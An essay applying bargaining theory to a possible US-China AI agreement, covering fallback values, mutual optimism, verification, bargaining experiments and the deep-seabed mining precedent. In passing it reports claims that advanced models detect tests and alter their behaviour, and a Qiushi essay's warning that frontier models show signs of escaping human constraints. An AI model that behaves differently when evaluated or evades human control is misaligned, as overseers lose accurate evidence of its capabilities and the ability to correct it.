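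Nash's solution does not always share this benefit. Suppose instead that the leader's fallback is equally likely to be 36 units or nothing, and the follower's is always nothing. Under Nash's formula, settling now gives the leader 61.8 units and the follower 38.2. The leader values waiting as much as a certain 62.4 units, and the follower values it as much as a certain 35.7, so the leader would rather wait. Both would prefer an immediate deal that gave the leader 63 units and the follower 37 over waiting, but Nash's formula does not produce that deal.

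Ehud Kalai's proportional solutions, which keep the two sides' gains in a fixed ratio, avoid this problem. If the two states must gain equal satisfaction, settling now gives a split of about 71/29, while waiting is worth only as much as a guaranteed 68 units or so to the leader and about 27 to the follower. In *Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem* (2022), Bossert and Peters used a weaker form of Thomson and Chun's condition to characterise this family of rules. Unlike Nash's formula, these rules require comparing one state's satisfaction with the other's, which is a drawback.

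Another kind of uncertainty, whether talks that fail today will succeed later, does not affect the split. Each side's fallback then includes the chance of a later deal. Suppose there is an even chance that the two states would eventually sign the 56.25/43.75 deal after a failure. Their fallbacks rise from 8 and −4.5 to about 32.1 and 19.6, but the difference between them is still 12.5, so the split does not change. De Clippel's *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (2004) shows that this holds for Nash's solution in general. If the frontier is reasonably smooth, Nash's solution is also the only rule with this property that always gives each side at least what it would expect if a fair draw decided who dictated the terms. Thomson and Chun used a related condition in another 1990 paper, *Nash solution and uncertain disagreement points*.

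These results assume that the two sides can put probabilities on the outcomes. If they can't, each might judge a bargaining rule by the smallest gain it could bring. Bossert and Peters found that a rule makes the best use of the available deals by this standard only if the two sides' gains always rise and fall together. Splitting the surplus equally meets this condition. But judging by the smallest gain leads both sides to focus on the mildest no-deal outcome, because that is where a deal adds least. In the table, that outcome is the safe race, where each side gains only 15 units from a deal, compared with 150 if the alternative is catastrophe.

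### When both states expect to win

If the two governments forecast different outcomes, d_A depends on the leader's beliefs and d_B on the follower's, as with differing fears of catastrophe. If the leader expects a race and the follower expects a freeze, their fallbacks are 45 and 15 and the split is 65/35. If the leader expects a freeze and the follower expects a race, the fallbacks are 20 and 25 and the split is 47.5/52.5. Both pairs of fallbacks leave plenty of room for a deal, even though at least one government must be wrong.

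Optimism about the same race is more dangerous. Suppose that winning is worth 60 and losing 10, as before. The leader thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and the follower thinks its own chance is 80 per cent. Then

d_A = 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55

d_B = 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50

The two sides need 105 units between them and there are only 100, so no division satisfies both. This is mutual optimism, as in Fearon's example of two people who are both certain they will win a fight, and here it leads to a race.

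The more winning is worth, the less optimism it takes to prevent a deal. If the leader puts its own chance of winning at p_A and the follower puts its own at p_B, their fallbacks add up to 20 + 50(p_A + p_B), so a deal is possible only if the two estimates total less than 1.6. The estimates would total 1 if the two sides agreed about the odds, which leaves considerable room for error. But if winning were worth 80, the limit would be about 1.14, and the talks would fail if the leader put its chance at 70 per cent and the follower put its own at 45 per cent.

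Until that point, every ten percentage points that a state adds to its own estimate raises its fallback by 5 units and its share by 2.5. A government therefore has little reason to question overconfident advisers unless it thinks the other side is overconfident too.

A danger that both sides recognise can make a deal possible again. Suppose both accept that the race has a 5 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves each at −100. The leader's fallback drops from 55 to 47.25 and the follower's from 50 to 42.5. The two fallbacks now total less than 90, so the sides can settle at about 52/48 even though each still expects to win. With these numbers, a shared risk of 1.7 per cent is enough for a deal.

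The states could also let the division depend on what happens, for example by agreeing that whichever of them first reaches some level of AI gets 60 units and the other gets 40. The leader expects 58 units from this and the follower expects 56, so both prefer it to a race. The winner also gets as much as it would by winning without a deal. But such an agreement rewards racing, which may destroy some of the gains it is meant to share. Basing the division on a comparison of models that already exist, on a date soon after signing, would reward racing less, but it would also be a poorer guide to who would have won.

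### When a state keeps its fallback secret

A government may also know something about its own fallback that the other doesn't. Suppose both states know that the leader's fallback is 45. The follower's is either 25 or 45, depending on how much it could earn from AI it builds and uses at home. Only the follower knows which, and the leader thinks the two are equally likely. In both cases the fallbacks total less than 100, so a deal would benefit both sides.

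If the leader can make one final offer, it can give the follower 45 units (or a fraction more), which the follower will always accept, and keep 55. Or it can offer 25. A follower with the lower fallback will accept, and the leader will get 75. A follower with the higher fallback will refuse, and the leader will get 45. The low offer brings the leader 60 on average, so it takes the risk, and the talks fail half the time even though neither side has made a mistake. Both sides would accept an even split in either case, but the leader has no reason to propose it.

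A danger shared by both sides can also help them reach a deal here. If failure left each side another 10 units worse off, the follower would settle for either 15 or 35. The leader would keep 65 by offering 35, which the follower would always accept, but would average 60 by offering 15.

Changing the rules of the negotiation can't always solve the problem. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite analyzed a buyer and a seller who each keep their own valuation secret and can't be sure that a trade would benefit both. They proved that no voluntary procedure guarantees a trade whenever one would benefit both, unless an outsider subsidizes it. States with secret fallbacks are in the same position if the fallbacks might total more than 100. If both states know that the total must be lower, some fixed split beats every possible fallback, as in the example.

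A follower with a strong fallback can try to prove it by holding out, because it loses less by waiting, but this takes a long time. If the leader knew how strong the follower's fallback was, they would split the gains 60/40 when it was weak and 50/50 when it was strong. Suppose the leader doesn't know, and offers 40 units now or 50 later in the hope that only a strong follower will wait. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a weak follower would also wait for the 50 unless the delay were longer than about ten years. Two states that were racing in the meantime would find out who was ahead long before then.

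### What tests and inspections could change

Evidence narrows the disagreement faster than waiting does. If joint tests convinced both optimistic governments that the leader's chance of winning was 70 per cent, the leader's fallback would fall from 55 to 45 and the follower's from 50 to 25, and they could settle at 60/40. To make a deal possible, the follower would only need to lower its estimate of its own chance from 80 per cent to a little under 70, even if the leader still put its own chance at 90.

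States that agree about the odds may do better by settling before the tests, to avoid a gamble on the results. But if both sides are too optimistic, they may need to see the results before they can settle.

The two governments would also argue about what to test. If the tests corrected only the follower's optimism and lowered its estimate to 30 per cent, the split would be 65/35 instead of 60/40. Each would therefore want tests in which it expects the other to do badly. The United States would presumably stress computing power, and China might prefer to compare how widely each country uses AI.

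Tests can't remove all the uncertainty either. Rendall and colleagues describe existing assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong, and point out that advanced models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A state might also have secretly broken into its rival's systems. The rival would then overestimate its own strength, and the intruder could not correct the mistake without giving up its access.

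Inspection has a similar drawback. A strong follower would like to show what it has, so refusing inspectors might suggest that it has little. But a strong follower could also refuse because inspectors would learn how to copy or attack its systems. On this problem, Katzke and Futerman draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state.

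Katzke and Futerman think this rules out arms control for AI in general, because civilian and military systems are so similar, but not for superintelligence. A project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and states could keep military systems out of the buildings that inspectors visit. They acknowledge that verification would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspections are therefore most useful early, while a project still needs data centres large enough to detect.

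Katzke and Futerman argue that inspection could be far from perfect and still be good enough, because they see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build superintelligence. A state that builds alone gets 2 and leaves the other with nothing. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same.

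But another of their examples implies a much stricter standard. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as losing control, so it builds. Inspections would change its mind only if they made it more than 90 per cent sure that China was holding back.

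The two examples differ mainly in how bad it is to be left behind, which is only slightly worse than a race between both states in the first example and as bad as extinction in the second. Governments that believe a rival's victory would end their independence will want nearly perfect inspections, and they are also most likely to fear what inspectors might find out.

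## Who gains from each description of the no-deal outcome

Tests and inspections will leave plenty of doubt about the no-deal outcome, so each government can argue for the description that suits it. The table lists the splits from the earlier examples for the case where both states accept the same description and treat it as certain.

| Accepted no-deal outcome | Leader's value | Follower's value | Surplus | Split |
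| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability race that ends safely | 45 | 25 | 30 | 60/40 |
| Frozen status quo | 20 | 15 | 65 | 52.5/47.5 |
| Open conflict, equal losses | −10 | −10 | 120 | 50/50 |
| Shared catastrophe, equal losses | −100 | −100 | 300 | 50/50 |
| Open conflict, leader loses more | −30 | −10 | 140 | 40/60 |

The leader does best if both sides accept that without a deal there would be a safe race, and the follower does best if they accept that there would be a war in which the leader has more to lose. The choice between these descriptions shifts 20 units from one side to the other, a fifth of the deal's total value. Which description favors each side depends on the assumed losses. In the earlier example of an accidental war that would hurt the follower more, the leader got 75 units, so a leader that expected to lose less than the follower in a war would have no reason to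 play down the danger.

A deal adds least under the description that gives the leader the most in this table. A president who convinced everyone that the country would do well in a race might get good terms abroad but then struggle to persuade the legislature that a deal was worth the trouble.

### Whose beliefs move the split

Suppose both states start out expecting a freeze, which gives the leader 52.5 and the follower 47.5. If the follower becomes convinced that the leader expects a race, and so values the leader's fallback at 45 instead of 20, the split moves to 65/35. If the follower then comes to expect a race too, its own fallback rises from 15 to 25 and the split moves to 60/40, because in these examples even the weaker state expects to earn more from a safe race than from today's AI.

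The leader therefore gains little by warning of a race. It gains more by convincing the follower that the leader would win and the follower would get little. If both believe the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the leader's fallback is 55, the follower's is 15, and the split is 70/30. The follower wants the leader to believe that the follower would do well in a race, for example because it will soon make its own advanced chips.

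### What Washington and Beijing have said

American officials talk mostly about winning. Trump declared in July 2025 that America started the AI race and would win it (Babic and Wong, 2026, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*). Rendall and colleagues quote him from September 2026 as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States leads China and will continue to. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne. He also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

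These statements are close to what the formula predicts a leader would say: winning is very valuable, the United States has good odds, and China's fallback is poor. That doesn't show that anyone is bluffing, because a president who sincerely believed that his country was ahead and that winning mattered would say the same things even if he expected no negotiation. American voters are also an audience for these statements.

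Some American behaviour fits the prediction less well. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China for a 25 per cent fee on the sales, and Senator Elizabeth Warren and others accused him of selling out national security. A government that expected the winner to take everything would be very unlikely to sell its rival chips for a fee. A day after his November 2026 meeting with Xi, Trump announced that both leaders wanted "joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). A leading state that cared only about its share would avoid drawing attention to a shared danger, because such a danger usually pushes the split towards 50/50.

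Xi has put more weight on safety than Trump. In Shenzhen he called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi also wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump objected to global rules, which leaves some room for an agreement between the two governments alone.

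The strongest Chinese statement came three days earlier in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, 青原 (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay says that during an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast self-improvement, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. It adds that military AI could lead to war by shortening the time for decisions, with an algorithm's misjudgement escalating a conflict. It argues that no country can handle such risks alone.

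In the table, a follower gains when both sides fear a catastrophe or a war, so the essay fits China's interest only if Washington comes to share the fear. In the earlier example, the follower got just 12 units when it alone was afraid. If the Chinese government expected Trump to stay unworried, it would do better to hide its alarm, so the essay may go against China's bargaining interest. The essay may also have little to do with bargaining. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, but some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

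The essay doesn't call for slowing down, and Chinese companies aren't slowing down. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The theory of races predicts this behavior from companies in a country that fears a catastrophe but doesn't trust its rival to hold back, but companies that didn't take the danger seriously would behave the same way.

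青原 also makes a fairness argument that doesn't depend on fallbacks. Citing the World Bank, the essay puts a few developed countries' share of large AI models at 87 per cent and of the industry's venture capital at 91 per cent. It blames unnamed countries for repeated export controls and for making rules in exclusive clubs. These complaints support a starting point of equal claims and imply that the gains should reach many countries besides the United States and China.

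### States, companies and campaigners outside the talks

A war or a catastrophe would also hurt countries that take no part in the bargaining. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a war over the island more likely. Countries excluded from the bargaining might therefore describe the no-deal outcome as a shared danger and demand a say in preventing it.

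Countries that don't lead in AI mostly ask for access to it. The British research institute Chatham House finds that middle powers (countries with some influence but no frontier AI industry) worry about being cut off from the technology, which has made them less keen on strict rules. Many developing countries put infrastructure, data and computing power ahead of regulation. The European Union has shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness, partly because of industry pressure and partly because it fears an American backlash.

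This makes sense for each country on its own. Suppose a middle power would lose 20 units in a catastrophe and could reduce the chance of one by a percentage point by campaigning for safety rules. The campaign would be worth 0.2 units to it, so if the same diplomatic effort could win it chips worth 1 unit, it would ask for the chips. But fifty countries that reason this way may all end up less safe than if they had campaigned together.

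A race also gives middle powers bargaining power, because rivals that want allies, customers and sites for data centres have to compete for them. Babic and Wong see potential leverage in Saudi Arabia's energy, India's engineers and specialised AI work in France and Israel. China has set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which 青原 presents as a response to calls from developing countries. A deal between the United States and China could end this competition, so a middle power might prefer that the two keep competing, as long as they do so peacefully.

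AI companies do not all gain from the race description. It helps any developer that wants fewer rules, and Chatham House notes that political leaders often use it to answer calls for a slowdown. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August 2026 of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Babic and Wong attribute a similar position to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argued that export controls were essential for the United States to win. But chip companies lose customers under those controls. Nvidia therefore has reason to stress the urgency of the race when it seeks permits to build at home, but to call it overblown when it seeks permission to sell abroad.

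Commercial interests do not explain everything companies say. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the appeal for ways to slow automated research, although a slowdown could reduce the value of their shares. They could still benefit if strict rules protected companies that are already ahead, but that would be true whether or not the danger is real.

Safety campaigners want the two states to reach a deal and have no direct stake in how the gains are split. The catastrophe description suits them because it gives the largest surplus in the table. But they may unintentionally affect the shares. The earlier calculation showed that a leader loses far more when it alone becomes more afraid than when both governments do. A campaign that succeeds only in Washington would therefore weaken the American position, which gives officials there some reason to resist it even if they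 find the argument convincing. Campaigners could address this by making the same case in Beijing.

### Speeches and costly actions

A description can change the split only if the other side believes it. If the leader could gain several units just by saying "we will race", it would say so whether or not it was true, and the follower would learn nothing. Economists call such statements cheap talk. An action is more convincing when it would be worth taking only if the description were true.

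Suppose that without a deal the leader would either race, which is worth 45 to it, or stop, which is worth 20, and the follower doesn't know which. The follower would get 15 without a deal. Convincing the follower that it would race is worth 12.5 to the leader. Suppose the leader can also build data centres that cost 15. If it plans to expand its AI industry, it earns back 13, so the net cost is 2. If it has no such plans, it earns back nothing and would be spending 15 to gain 12.5. Only a leader that meant to race would build, so the follower can treat the data centres as credible evidence that it would.

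The investment under way is far larger than any bluff would need. Chatham House cites industry estimates that the biggest cloud companies will spend $527 billion on equipment and buildings worldwide in 2026. This is good evidence that development would continue without a deal, but weaker evidence of what either government would do, since the companies are spending for profit.

The governments' own actions are harder to interpret. Washington gave up sales when it tightened chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. A state preparing to race might do that, but so would a state worried about cyberattacks. Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s. If those chips are better than what is available in China, the buyers are accepting weaker AI now in return for independence later, which makes China's claim that it can manage alone more believable.

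Neither government has made a comparable sacrifice to show that it fears a catastrophe, such as delaying its own most advanced systems or letting inspectors in. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. Refusing inspection doesn't prove that a government is unafraid, because inspectors might also be spies. China is preparing for the danger, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Preparing at home is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a position in the race, so it is weaker evidence of how large Beijing thinks the risk is.

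### Whether talk of a race helps to start one

Rendall and colleagues worry that talk could start a race, which makes sense if each government would hold back as long as it expected the other to. In the RAND example with a cost of 20, a country holds back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. A few speeches that lowered its estimate from 60 to 40 per cent would make it accelerate.

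The leader should weigh this risk against what it might gain from the description. Suppose that the two states would freeze if the talks failed, but that American talk of a race would lead them to race instead. The race carries a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses 200 units. The leader's fallback falls from 20 to 8.25 and the follower's from 15 to −8.75, so the split moves from 52.5/47.5 to 58.5/41.5. The leader gains 6 units if the talks succeed and loses 11.75 if they fail. Talking up the race therefore benefits the leader on average only if the talks have less than about a 34 per cent chance of failing. The follower is worse off in both cases, so it has good reason to object to the word "race".

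Babic and Wong object to the word "race" on different grounds. They argue that a race is a contest for something only one side can enjoy, but many people can use an AI model at once, and anyone can run DeepSeek's openly licensed models. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters who work together catch a stag and hunters who work alone each catch a rabbit. Both outcomes are stable, but everyone does better by cooperating.

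The stag hunt comparison is persuasive for commercial AI, but less so for military AI, where one state's advantage is another's loss. Even in a stag hunt, the hunters have to divide the stag, and each can refuse a share worth less than the rabbit it could catch alone. States would therefore still argue about which of them would do better without a deal.

Avoiding the word "race" doesn't make a race less likely if the two states would race anyway. Hundreds of billions of dollars are already going into data centres, so a government that called the no-deal outcome a freeze would probably persuade nobody. The objection matters most where the governments are undecided, perhaps about a dedicated national project to build superintelligence. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended such a project, modelled on the Manhattan Project. That kind of recommendation may alarm China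 even before the project receives any money.

### How strongly people respond to a better fallback

Under the formula, if either side's fallback rises by one unit, that side's share rises by half a unit. *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013) tested this in the laboratory. Pairs of volunteers bargained over how to divide a sum of money, and if they failed to agree, each received a disagreement payoff. These payoffs were drawn at random from between 5 and 45 per cent of the sum. The payoffs and pairings changed from round to round, and both players knew the sum and both payoffs.

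Some pairs played a demand game, in which each player made a single demand without seeing the other's and received it only if the two demands fitted within the total. Other pairs could make and accept proposals freely until time ran out. In the demand game, raising a player's disagreement payoff by one unit raised that player's demand by about 0.2, and raising the opponent's by one unit lowered it by slightly less. In open bargaining, both effects were about 0.3. Overall, players responded about half as much as the theory predicts. The shortfall appeared in both early and late rounds and persisted when the experimenters changed the stakes moderately. Risk aversion cannot explain it, but a simple model in which people also care about the other player's payoff can.

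If states behaved the same way, the choice of description would matter half as much. The split would be 55/45 if the no-deal outcome were a race, about 51/49 if it were a freeze, and 45/55 if it were a war in which the leader loses more. The gap between the leader's best and worst rows in the table would shrink from 20 units to 10.

Anbarci and Feltovich's follow-up, *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (2017), reports an experiment in which 176 people at the University of Aberdeen earned their disagreement payoffs by encoding strings of letters as numbers, at 15 pence a string. Each pair then bargained over £10. Because some players had an easier task, in about a quarter of the pairs one player had a disagreement payoff of more than £5 and would have received less from an equal split than from no deal.

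When neither player's fallback payoff exceeded half the total, players who reached agreement in open bargaining responded about 68 per cent as much as predicted, and 42 per cent of their agreements were equal splits. When one fallback did exceed half, the response rose to 87 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from the full prediction, and only 8 per cent of agreements were equal. The natural explanation is that a 50/50 split attracts people unless it gives one of them less than their fallback. In the running example, a leader whose fallback is 45 might still accept 50 units because the split looks fair, but a leader whose fallback is 55 would not. A leader may therefore gain a great deal by convincing the follower that the race is worth more than half the total to it.

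Even with full information, a fifth of the pairs in open bargaining failed to agree, although a deal could always have benefited both players.

States with better fallbacks probably get better terms too, but the size of the effect may be quite different. Governments have more at stake than £10, employ professional negotiators and answer to people at home. A deal that combines chips, money and promises of restraint also has no obvious equal split, so concern for fairness may push terms less strongly towards the middle. Past treaties have set both equal and unequal terms. New START in 2010 allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, despite their very unequal economies. In 1922 the Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan only three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain could each have. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions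 and knew that Japan would settle for that ratio.

The experiments also did not test persuasion, because the players knew the disagreement payoffs exactly. Negotiations over the deep seabed are a better case, because governments argued over the no-deal outcome itself.

### Who may mine the seabed without a treaty

Lumps of metal-rich rock lie on the ocean floor outside any country's waters. In the 1960s governments began to ask who should profit from them. Rich countries had the technology to mine them, and developing countries wanted a share of the proceeds.

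In December 1969 the UN General Assembly declared that states and companies must not exploit this part of the seabed, and that no claim to it would be recognized, until an international regime existed. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions. Most of the votes in favor came from developing countries. The United States voted against the resolution and did not consider itself bound by it.

The two sides were arguing about the no-deal outcome. Suppose a treaty would be worth 100 units. If mining has to wait for a treaty, both sides get nothing without one, and the split is 50/50. If countries with the technology can legally mine without a treaty and would earn 30 units that way, they get 65 units and the other side gets 35. Winning the legal question would therefore be worth 15 units to either side.

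In 1980, while talks on a treaty continued, Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. It treated mining as one of the freedoms of the high seas, like fishing, and let the government license American companies until a treaty came into force for the United States. Several other industrial countries passed similar laws. Passing a law was a stronger step than making a speech, but it required far less investment than opening a mine. The United States issued four exploration licences in 1984, but nobody mined commercially. Metal prices were low, and companies were reluctant to invest billions without a title that other countries would recognise.

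The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, favoured developing countries. It set up an International Seabed Authority with its own mining enterprise, limited production and could require companies to sell their technology. President Reagan refused to sign. By late 1993 enough countries had ratified the convention to bring it into force. Nearly all of them were developing countries, and they would have had to run the Authority without the states that had the money and equipment for mining. A new agreement in 1994 dropped the production limits and compulsory technology transfer, and promised the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. The United States signed that agreement, but the Senate never approved it.

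The rich countries therefore got better terms, although they had not gone ahead with the mining they had threatened. Their leverage probably came from being able to stay out of the treaty. Because mining was unprofitable, they lost little by waiting, while a treaty without them offered the developing countries almost no income. Bargaining power may not fully explain the terms, because many governments had also lost faith in central planning by 1994, and the agreement mentions a growing reliance on market principles.

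The original dispute returned in April 2025, when Trump signed an executive order to speed up permits under the 1980 law, including permits for international waters. China's foreign ministry said the order violated international law. Critics such as James (2026), in *A Vancouver Company’s Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*, see the permits as a way around UN protections. The order also required officials to report on whether an international scheme for sharing the benefits would be feasible, so the United States left open the possibility of a deal even while asserting its right to mine alone.

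The Authority still has no mining rules, and its council postponed them again in July 2026 (Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*). In September conservation groups sued over the first exploration application that the US government had certified under the 1980 law since Trump took office, filed by the American arm of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The groups say officials withheld documents the public had a right to see (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)).

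Governments disagreed about what states were allowed to do on the seabed, whereas with AI they disagree mainly about what will happen. They could also put off the seabed question for half a century because the minerals stayed where they were, but AI keeps advancing while they argue. The seabed case still suggests that a legal claim to a fallback brings little leverage until somebody can profitably act on it. This may soon be tested, because The Metals Company expects a decision on both its exploration licence and its permit to mine by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). If it gets the permit and brings up ore that other countries are willing to buy, mining without the treaty will be a real alternative.
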